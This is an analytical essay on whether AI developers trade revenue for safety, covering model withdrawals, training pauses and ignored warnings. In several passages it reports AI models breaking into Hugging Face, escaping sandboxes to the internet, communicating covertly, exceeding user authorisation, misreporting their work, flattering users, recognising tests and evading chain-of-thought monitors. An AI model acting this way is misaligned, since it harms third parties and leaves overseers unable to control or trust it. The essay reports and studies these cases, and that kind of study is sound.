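| Anthropic keeps Claude private, 2022 to March 2023 | A head start in chatbots | Worry about speeding up a race | Limited means to serve the public | Yes |
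| OpenAI keeps back a tool for marking ChatGPT's text, reported in 2024 | Nothing it was selling | Doubts about side effects, and a survey predicting lost usage | Keeping users | No |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | The goodwill of attached users | The launch of GPT-5 | Running fewer models | No |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Very little usage | Falling use | Lower costs, fewer lawsuits | No |
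| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Sales to the general public | The model's hacking abilities | Publicity, a shortage of chips | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Two weeks of training, and computing power for monitoring | The Hugging Face break-in and a warning about Astra | Avoiding another break-in | No |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, September 2026 | Some sales to security professionals | The model's Critical rating | Avoiding liability | No |
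| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | 11 days of training | A model's escape to the internet | Pressure from officials and the press | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A flagship launch | Poor results in internal tests | Pressure from officials, and a substitute on sale | Yes |
| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Unknown | Safety and security concerns, according to Meta | Resisting an industry-wide slowdown | Unclear |

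Three of the ten cases, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, count as evidence of concern for safety. None of the three withdrew a product that the public was already using. The training pauses were expensive, but they don't count because a company with no concern for safety would also have wanted to stop its agents from breaking into other people's systems.

### Anthropic's two early restrictions

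Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company has said it didn't want to speed up AI development. It started offering Claude commercially in March 2023.

The companies' revenues give a rough idea of what Anthropic lost by going second. Anthropic's 2023 revenue was about 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of that year. Going second explains only part of this gap, because OpenAI had more money, an established API and, from March 2023, GPT-4.

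Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 is modest evidence that it put safety ahead of commercial gain. The decision counts as a costly signal because Anthropic had a working product, saw that others might get ahead of it, and faced no public pressure to wait. But the commercial value of chatbots became clear only later, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly to test its own infrastructure, so holding one back may not have taken much resolve. Anthropic was also a small company that might have struggled to serve millions of people.

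By April 2026, Anthropic knew what a leading model could earn, which makes its handling of Claude Mythos Preview more informative about its motives. It offered the model only to selected technology partners, to help defenders prepare. Publicity may partly explain the restriction, because a model considered too dangerous to sell attracts more attention than an ordinary launch, but a preview of a week or two could have drawn most of that attention. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its next flagship for the general public after the spring's Opus models, on 9 June, about two months later.

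A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. Large models cost more to run, and Anthropic's run rate grew more than sevenfold in the first nine months of 2026, so demand may well have exceeded its supply of chips. A company that couldn't serve everyone would have a reason to describe the limit as caution, and it would probably pick the customers who could pay most. Large technology companies fit that description as well as they fit that of defenders, so the list of partners is poor evidence either way.

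Anthropic's actions once it had more chips would be better evidence. Opening the same model to everybody without new safeguards would suggest that the shortage was the real reason, while keeping the restriction or adding protections before widening access would suggest that safety mattered more. Even on the sceptical reading, a shortage explains only why Anthropic limited the number of customers. The company could have done that by charging more or keeping a waiting list, without publishing a long account of the model's dangers.

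### A tool that OpenAI did not release

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a tool for marking text written by ChatGPT but had held it back for about a year. The tool slightly changes how the model chooses its words, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but a detection program can find. According to the newspaper, it worked 99.9% of the time given enough text. Teachers could have used it to catch students who handed in ChatGPT's work as their own.

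OpenAI had also surveyed its users, and nearly a third said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival's chatbot did not. Such answers usually overstate what people will do, but few companies would ignore them.

OpenAI said it was also cautious because people could remove the mark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and because the tool might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a language that isn't their own. Both objections are reasonable, but students who cheat casually might not bother to remove the mark, and the risk of stigma depends on how schools use the results.

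Unlike in the other cases, OpenAI withheld a safeguard and kept selling the product. If the survey influenced the decision, as the newspaper's account suggests, OpenAI gave up a possible protection to avoid losing users. The survey question also illustrates the coordination problem that O'Brien and his co-authors identify. Users objected to ChatGPT alone marking its text, so a rule requiring every chatbot to do so would have removed much of the commercial cost.

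### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company said it wanted one system that would choose the right model for each question, and did not give safety as the reason. Fewer models are also cheaper to maintain.

Many users were upset. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth or described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to it again, and Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever removed it for good.

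The GPT-4o episode shows how expensive it is to withdraw a model, even with a newer one to replace it. It also makes withdrawal for safety reasons look harder, because the users who protested most were often the most attached to the model, and a developer worried about emotional dependence would have the most reason to change the product for them. OpenAI's quick reversal shows how soon the company will give way when withdrawal threatens subscriptions. It doesn't prove that OpenAI would put users' loyalty above their welfare, since the company had not removed GPT-4o to protect them.

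OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. By then, families had sued OpenAI, blaming GPT-4o for harm to vulnerable users. The company had a legal reason to drop the model and little commercial reason to keep it, so the retirement is almost no evidence either way about its concern for safety.

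### Limits on Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but gave only a small group access to the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI's own rules required strong safeguards for a model at the Critical level, and these limits helped it meet that requirement. In O'Brien's terms, OpenAI restricted some abilities and some users while still selling the model for everything else.

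OpenAI kept this arrangement for its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Only a smaller group, approved separately under a programme called Daybreak Red, was to get a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes. Approval covers one field and one use, and OpenAI monitors what approved users do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) notes that OpenAI expects the stricter safeguards to hinder some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing.

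OpenAI therefore loses some sales to security professionals, who would be among the most eager buyers of a strong hacking model. It restricted these abilities even though Brockman had argued that doing so delays defenders, which is slight evidence of sincerity. But security testing is only one of many uses for Astra, and a single serious attack carried out with the model could cost the company far more than those customers pay, so a purely commercial developer would probably have imposed similar limits.

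### Two pauses in training

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's August pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which had already done harm, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, a warning of future harm. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

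OpenAI had gone further straight after the break-in, when it stopped its leading models from running in research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each task individually before allowing it to resume. On 18 August, many tasks involving Astra were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

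OpenAI described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It said the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. That monitoring continues after training resumes, so it is better evidence of commitment than the two-week pause.

The monitoring also includes a small stopping rule. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas OpenAI's release rules leave much more to its executives' judgement.

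The pause was narrower than the headlines suggested, since smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers all continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Pausing training avoids most of the problems that make developers reluctant to withdraw a model, because customers' software keeps working. OpenAI started selling GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the announcement.

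In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again, this time stopping reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws and services OpenAI had misconfigured. They also found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the faults and reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data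 compression program, so the exercise helped other companies too.

These findings suggest that the pause had a real purpose, because OpenAI found and fixed problems that it would otherwise have trained around. They also suggest that its earlier precautions were inadequate. OpenAI had spent August strengthening the same environments, yet a model got out in September and the red team later found more ways out.

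Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were enough. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

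Both pauses followed incidents, and by September OpenAI faced an investigation as well as public criticism. Even a company interested only in revenue would want to avoid another break-in and the lawsuits that might follow. But it might have chosen a shorter pause, or fixed the faulty configuration and carried on, so the pauses are some evidence that OpenAI takes the escape of its own models seriously. Escape is also the risk where its commercial and safety interests overlap most.

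### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of OpenAI holding back a nearly finished flagship, which critics say never happens. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks the model does without human help.

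In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. These faults are particularly serious in a product meant to work alone, because a user who isn't watching depends on the model's own report.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and set no new date. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding work less often, but had not reached the required standard for staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, attributes much the same explanation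 to the New York Times.

The decision was more expensive because OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

By a rough calculation, the delay may have cost OpenAI between $160 million and $450 million in sales. This assumes that its run rate was near $70 billion, as unnamed sources claimed, and that the new flagship would have raised it by 5%, which is an invented figure. Each day of delay would then cost about $10 million. Customers got the next Astra, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, between 17 and 47 days after the October launch they would otherwise have had. The estimated loss is large, but small for a company whose investors were discussing a valuation above a trillion dollars.

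OpenAI also had other models to sell. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model in the same series, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, its best available model, was less than a month old and stayed on the market at five times the price.

The Sol launch can be read in two ways. If OpenAI judged each model on its own results, it had no reason to hold back Sol for Astra's faults, and a more capable model that works alone needs to be more reliable. But the launch also limited the commercial damage, and it came a day after OpenAI disclosed deceptive behaviour in a closely related model. OpenAI did not explain how Sol had done on the same tests, as a company that wanted to reassure people would have.

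GPT-6.1 Astra had not harmed any member of the public when OpenAI shelved it, so the shelving belongs with the early decisions. But it came weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, when another misbehaving model would have been disastrous for the company's reputation. Even a company with little concern for safety would have been more likely to shelve a model then. Using an invented figure of 15% for the chance that such a company would do so under official scrutiny, the shelving raises the odds that OpenAI was sincere from even to only two to one. It is still evidence of sincerity, but weaker than it would have been without the break-in and the scrutiny.

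### Meta's delay

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He said this while implying that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown. Meta has an interest in making this claim, because if companies already slow down when they need to, there is less reason to force them to.

The delay might still be a sacrifice. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models, so a late model costs Meta less. Without knowing how long the delay lasted or what the tests found, an outsider can't tell whether Meta held the model back for safety or because it wasn't ready.

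### What had happened to the models by December 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it to the public, and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after confirming that decision. According to OpenAI's figures in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and cost less than a third as much to run. Skipping a version seems to have done OpenAI little lasting commercial damage.

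It is less clear that the extra weeks fixed the problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, which also gave users unreliable accounts of what it had done. The new model may be much more honest than GPT-6.1 and still slightly worse than GPT-6, and OpenAI did disclose the problem. But if OpenAI's standard for release was that a model report its work at least as honestly as the last one, GPT-6.2 did not clearly meet it.

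Launching GPT-6.2 with that flaw should lower an observer's confidence in the company's sincerity a little. If a convenient company were one and a half times as likely as a sincere one to do this, the two-to-one odds of sincerity after the shelving would fall to four to three, a probability of about 57%.

Two other findings concern the safeguards OpenAI had built during its pauses. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results in safety tests less reassuring. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to become nearly useless where it matters most, but grants that monitors can still catch particular acts of sabotage if they see both the reasoning and the actions. The system OpenAI announced in August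 also examines actions and the model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend entirely on the written reasoning.

OpenAI restarted all the training it had paused. It resumed its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold, and ended the September pause on 1 October. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, a lasting change from its practice before July.

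Only the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in seems to have been taken out of use entirely. OpenAI said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off its own researchers' access. The company had never intended to release it, so the shutdown affected its research but not its sales.

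## How warnings and user feedback were handled

Companies rarely shelve a finished model, but they constantly get warnings and complaints from users, testers and their own staff. These are most revealing when acting on them would have delayed a launch or made a product less popular.

### Bing and the complaints from India

Microsoft started testing a chat feature for its search engine, Bing, in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user there posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. Louise Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that the company's representative on the forum did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.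 In the same thread, which Simon Willison quotes in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the chatbot refused a user's feedback, claiming to be "perfect and superior".

Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group on 7 February 2023, 76 days after that post. Journalists soon encountered the same behaviour, and Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a disturbing conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

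According to a different account in The Star (2023), Microsoft had spent months tuning Bing's models to fix aggressive replies, some dating back to November. Both accounts could be true if engineers were working on a fault that Parakhin had never heard about. Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the chatbot had given the replies users posted in their complaints, although Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

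If Parakhin was right, nobody at Microsoft ignored a warning on purpose. But this is still a bad result for iterative deployment, because Microsoft had run a public test for two years, users had plainly reported the fault, and the report had not reached an executive responsible for the product. Collecting feedback is easy, but somebody also has to read it and be able to delay a launch because of it.

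Within days of the press covering the problem, Microsoft limited each chat to five turns, since the chatbot tended to go wrong in long conversations. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that users had documented that pattern before the launch, so Microsoft could probably have set the same limit in November.

The Decoder set out an argument for releasing the chatbot early that is fair in principle: large AI models can do society good only if companies develop them together with society. But Microsoft had already done this in India, and it hadn't told the public about the test or what it had learned. A company spokesperson told Matsakis that the lessons from India had helped to shape the new Bing, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that its researchers had studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure them. Microsoft also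 had a failure to learn from in 2016, when it took another chatbot off Twitter in less than 24 hours after users got it to write racist messages.

OpenAI, which coined the term "iterative deployment" and supplied the technology behind the new Bing, had reportedly advised Microsoft against the launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays this from a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft also had competition from OpenAI's ChatGPT to consider. Some employees worried at the time that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing, while others argued that Bing could benefit from what OpenAI had learned from the public's use of ChatGPT.

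Microsoft says that it and OpenAI also have a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they set up in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. According to a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without this safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. It isn't clear whether the users who complained in November had GPT-4, because Microsoft's public statement about India mentions only "earlier models". Either way, skipping the review for a small trial abroad exempts the trial from the caution that is supposed to make trials safe.

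### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's handling of an update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case, because the company published a detailed account of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

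The sycophancy was partly caused by user feedback. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals are used to rate a model's responses, and for this update OpenAI added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards agreeing. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

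The case for learning from users is complicated because "feedback" can mean either evidence that a model harmed someone or a rating of how much people enjoyed it. Developers who defend iterative deployment mean evidence of harm, but ratings are far easier to collect, and training on them makes a product more appealing whether or not it becomes safer.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launching it.

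| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | Mostly about malicious users, with no measure of sycophancy |
| Experienced staff trying the model by hand | Some said it "felt" slightly off, mainly in tone and style |
| An A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares results | Users seemed to like it |

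OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company had to decide whether some expert testers' subjective doubts were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model.

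The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The correction was fast and unusually candid. OpenAI also learned how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which would have been difficult to learn in a laboratory. OpenAI had seen much less of such use a year earlier.

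Some testers had sensed the fault before launch, though none had called it sycophancy, so OpenAI did not need the public to find it. Public release gave the company a reason to take the testers' doubts seriously, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, by the company's count in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), and many of them were making fun of the model. But persuading OpenAI this way exposed a very large number of people to the fault.

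An A/B test would probably have missed the worst effects even if OpenAI had run it for longer. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 1,000 and the rest like it slightly better. A trial on 10,000 people would harm about ten of them, and the average rating would still go up. If the update were released to 500 million people, it would harm 500,000. These numbers are invented, but averages can hide rare, serious harm in general, and a developer can detect it only by looking for a particular harm among the people most likely to suffer it.

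OpenAI's A/B tests also measure usage patterns, which are close to a measure of revenue. In November 2025 the New York Times, citing employees, reported that people with the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, and that in October the head of ChatGPT had given staff a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The measurement that prevailed in April was therefore the one most closely tied to OpenAI's business. This doesn't prove that OpenAI knowingly traded safety for growth, since any company would watch such numbers to see whether people find a product useful. The same imbalance was much worse in the Neurontin trial.

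OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unreliable or harmful personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers. Such promises are weak evidence until the company has to give something up to keep them, so its later conduct is more informative. Seventeen months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over the kind of behaviour it had promised to take seriously.

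### Employees who asked for more monitoring

On 29 September 2026, a day after OpenAI confirmed that decision, the New York Times reported on a warning with a different outcome. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, republished the article in full.

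Months later, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

The Times saw the messages, so the case does not rest on memory. The case is also the closest thing on record to a direct test of whether a warning can delay a launch. The employees raised a safety problem in writing, before any harm, with people who could act on it, and by this account the launch date took priority. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that executives had dismissed those concerns or acted on them too slowly.

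Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company takes any security concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting safety issues and had slowed some AI development. As quoted, he did not address the instruction to test quickly. Executives may have had a reason that the emails don't record, such as other safeguards they considered sufficient. According to OpenAI employees, Greg Brockman made many of the daily security decisions with the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. Brockman had said in September that engineers began work on a stronger sandbox early in the year. That may be true, but the employees were asking about monitoring, which lets people see what a model is trying to do, whereas a sandbox limits what it can reach.

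How much this should lower confidence in OpenAI's sincerity depends on how reliable the account is. The invented chances used earlier for hurried tests after a written warning were 10% for a sincere company and 40% for a convenient one, which would divide the odds of sincerity by four. But a newspaper may also publish such a story about managers who handled the warning reasonably. If that possibility adds ten percentage points to each chance, they become 20% and 50%, and the odds fall to two-fifths of what they were. Someone who put the odds of sincerity at four to three after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra would now put the chance that the company is sincere at about 35%.

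Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release (carried by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). Its five sources said some employees came to think management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Three of them described lapses that bear directly on the later escapes. They said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, and that employees often modified these tools and did not always test the changes.

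OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. That was a substantial response, because it took those engineers away from product work. But it came after the break-in, and some of the warnings were years old by then.

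Outsiders who reported flaws had a similar experience. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems, and Stuckey wrote in a shared chat channel that it was "pretty sad" how far the researchers had gone to prove it. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a bug that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. His report to the official programme went unaddressed until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the bug. A company that relies on learning from problems after release needs a reporting process that works for people without contacts there.

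### The pause on the long-running model

OpenAI published its own example of the policy working on 20 July 2026, the month of the break-in. It had paused the long-running model after failures during internal use, then restored it once it had built new tests and safeguards. OpenAI argued that starting small had let it fix the gaps before expanding access.

The credit is partly deserved, because people saw a problem and the company stopped before any member of the public had used the model. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, so the episode is better evidence for limited access and close monitoring than for public release. The two employees had said that monitoring was lacking elsewhere in the company.

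The new safeguards also let the user overrule a false alarm. If the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue. OpenAI said the first version was deliberately conservative and that it had been tuning the system to interrupt people less without weakening it. Users will want fewer interruptions, just as customers want fewer refusals, so this adjustment needs the most outside checking, but OpenAI published no figures on it.

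OpenAI's response to the long-running model differs from the other responses in what was at stake.

| Case | Early warning | First response | What led to a change | What acting early would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | Users' complaints in India, November 2022 | Launch 11 weeks later | Press coverage | A later launch, with ChatGPT already popular |
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts, April 2025 | Launch | Public reaction and OpenAI's own monitoring | An update that users liked |
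| Monitoring of new models | Employees' emails, months before July 2026 | An instruction to test quickly | The break-in at Hugging Face | Possibly a launch date |
| Long-running model | Failures during internal use, by early summer 2026 | A pause | The failures themselves | Some research time |

In these four cases, the company acted on the first warning only when no launch was pending. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly as journalists write far more about warnings that companies ignored than about those they heeded. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is an important exception, because internal test results did stop a launch, although only after the break-in.

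### What former employees say

Jan Leike gave the best-known criticism from inside when he resigned in May 2024. He complained about a shortage of computing power and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders (Fortune, 2025). As co-lead of the Superalignment team, he knew at first hand how the company treated long-term safety research, but his job gave him less knowledge of how it decided on launches. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gives him an interest in the criticism, but someone who sincerely thought OpenAI careless about safety would also be likely to move there.

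David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models. In October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to CNA, he wrote that the company relies heavily on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and that it was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

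He objects to the method itself. Learning by trial and error requires errors, so a company that repeats the method often enough should expect a serious one. If each launch had a 5% chance of a serious failure (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 46% over 12 launches and 92% over 50. OpenAI hopes that better safeguards after each failure will lower the risk per launch, but more capable models could raise it again.

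Aviation also learned a great deal from crashes, as defenders of OpenAI could point out, but regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and no single crash can cause a worldwide disaster. The disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst error could be. Trial and error suits a sycophantic chatbot, which OpenAI could replace within a day, much better than an agent that breaks into another company's systems.

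OpenAI replied to Robinson that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. By October 2026 it could cite examples of both. These show that the company sometimes stops, but they don't address Robinson's complaint, which was about how careful it is the rest of the time.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year from May 2024, gives a more favourable account in *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025). He writes that safety is "more of a thing" there than readers of its critics would guess, and that many people work on it. He saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and manipulated political answers, than to theoretical ones, such as an AI seeking power. Most of this work goes unpublished, and he thinks OpenAI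 should publish more of it. He also writes that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing.

His memoir is useful partly because he had no grievance and wasn't trying to prove a point about release policy. He helped launch Codex, which a team of about 17 built in seven weeks, often working until midnight, because "every week counted". Five of them stayed up until four in the morning before the launch. He tells this with pride, and it fits Robinson's description of sprinting well, although working fast doesn't by itself mean testing badly.

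French-Owen also writes that OpenAI pays close attention to Twitter, and that if a post about the company goes viral, someone there will probably read and consider it. This responsiveness is admirable, and it would help explain why public mockery led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update after testers' doubts had not stopped its release. It also means harms that don't make good posts, or that happen to people who tell nobody, are less likely to lead to changes.

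He acknowledges that he saw only a small part of a large company whose teams differ greatly, and he worked on a product. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to over 3,000 during his year there, so he and Leike in a sense worked for different companies. He also thought he might go back, and he thanked many former colleagues by name, so he had some reason to be kind.

### Testimony under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Several former insiders testified at the trial, which was held in federal court in Oakland in April and May 2026.

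Helen Toner, a former director, said in a recorded deposition that OpenAI gave safety less priority once it had a for-profit arm. Tasha McCauley, another former director, shared her concerns, according to Courthouse News. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who joined in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, testified that OpenAI had changed from a research organisation into a more "product-focused" one. According to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, she also described Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Her testimony supports Hagey's account, though both may come from the same people.

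Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence. According to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the safety board. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled others about the need for one, which may be the same episode. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that an expert witness, asked to assume that Molo could prove this, said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct, but his answer is not evidence that the conduct occurred.

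If Murati is right, the episode is more damaging than a hurried test. A company that skips a review because it disagrees about the risk may be sincere, but a chief executive who invents an exemption knows he is giving a false reason. The exemption would then be a pretext for skipping this one review, but that would not show that OpenAI's public case for iterative deployment is also a pretext.

Testimony under oath deserves more weight than a post on social media because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and the other side can question them. But lawyers choose what to ask and which parts of a recording to play. Musk's side used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, while OpenAI used recordings of McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders had believed they needed huge outside investment. OpenAI argued that the suit was an attempt to undermine a competitor.

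The witnesses on each side also had interests. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI confirmed under cross-examination that his shares in the company were worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Murati had left to found her own AI company. The news reports need care too. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attaches the same words to Musk.

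### Selection and hindsight

The number of critics is the least useful part of this testimony. Suppose two companies each have 3,000 employees, and one sincerely uses iterative deployment for safety while the other uses safety as a convenient rationale. If 1% of staff at the first and 10% at the second think their company neglects safety, that is 30 people and 300 people, and either company could easily have ten who speak to journalists. In June 2024, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees organised an open letter accusing the industry of recklessness, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). Nine critics are too few to show which kind of company OpenAI is.

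The silence of other current and former employees is also weak evidence in OpenAI's favour. Until 2024 the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote that he signed only to avoid losing shares he had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, gave up his shares so that he could speak. According to Fortune (2024), Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Some current employees signed the open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. People with favourable views face no such pressure, although OpenAI's secrecy makes it hard for anyone to describe its safety work in detail.

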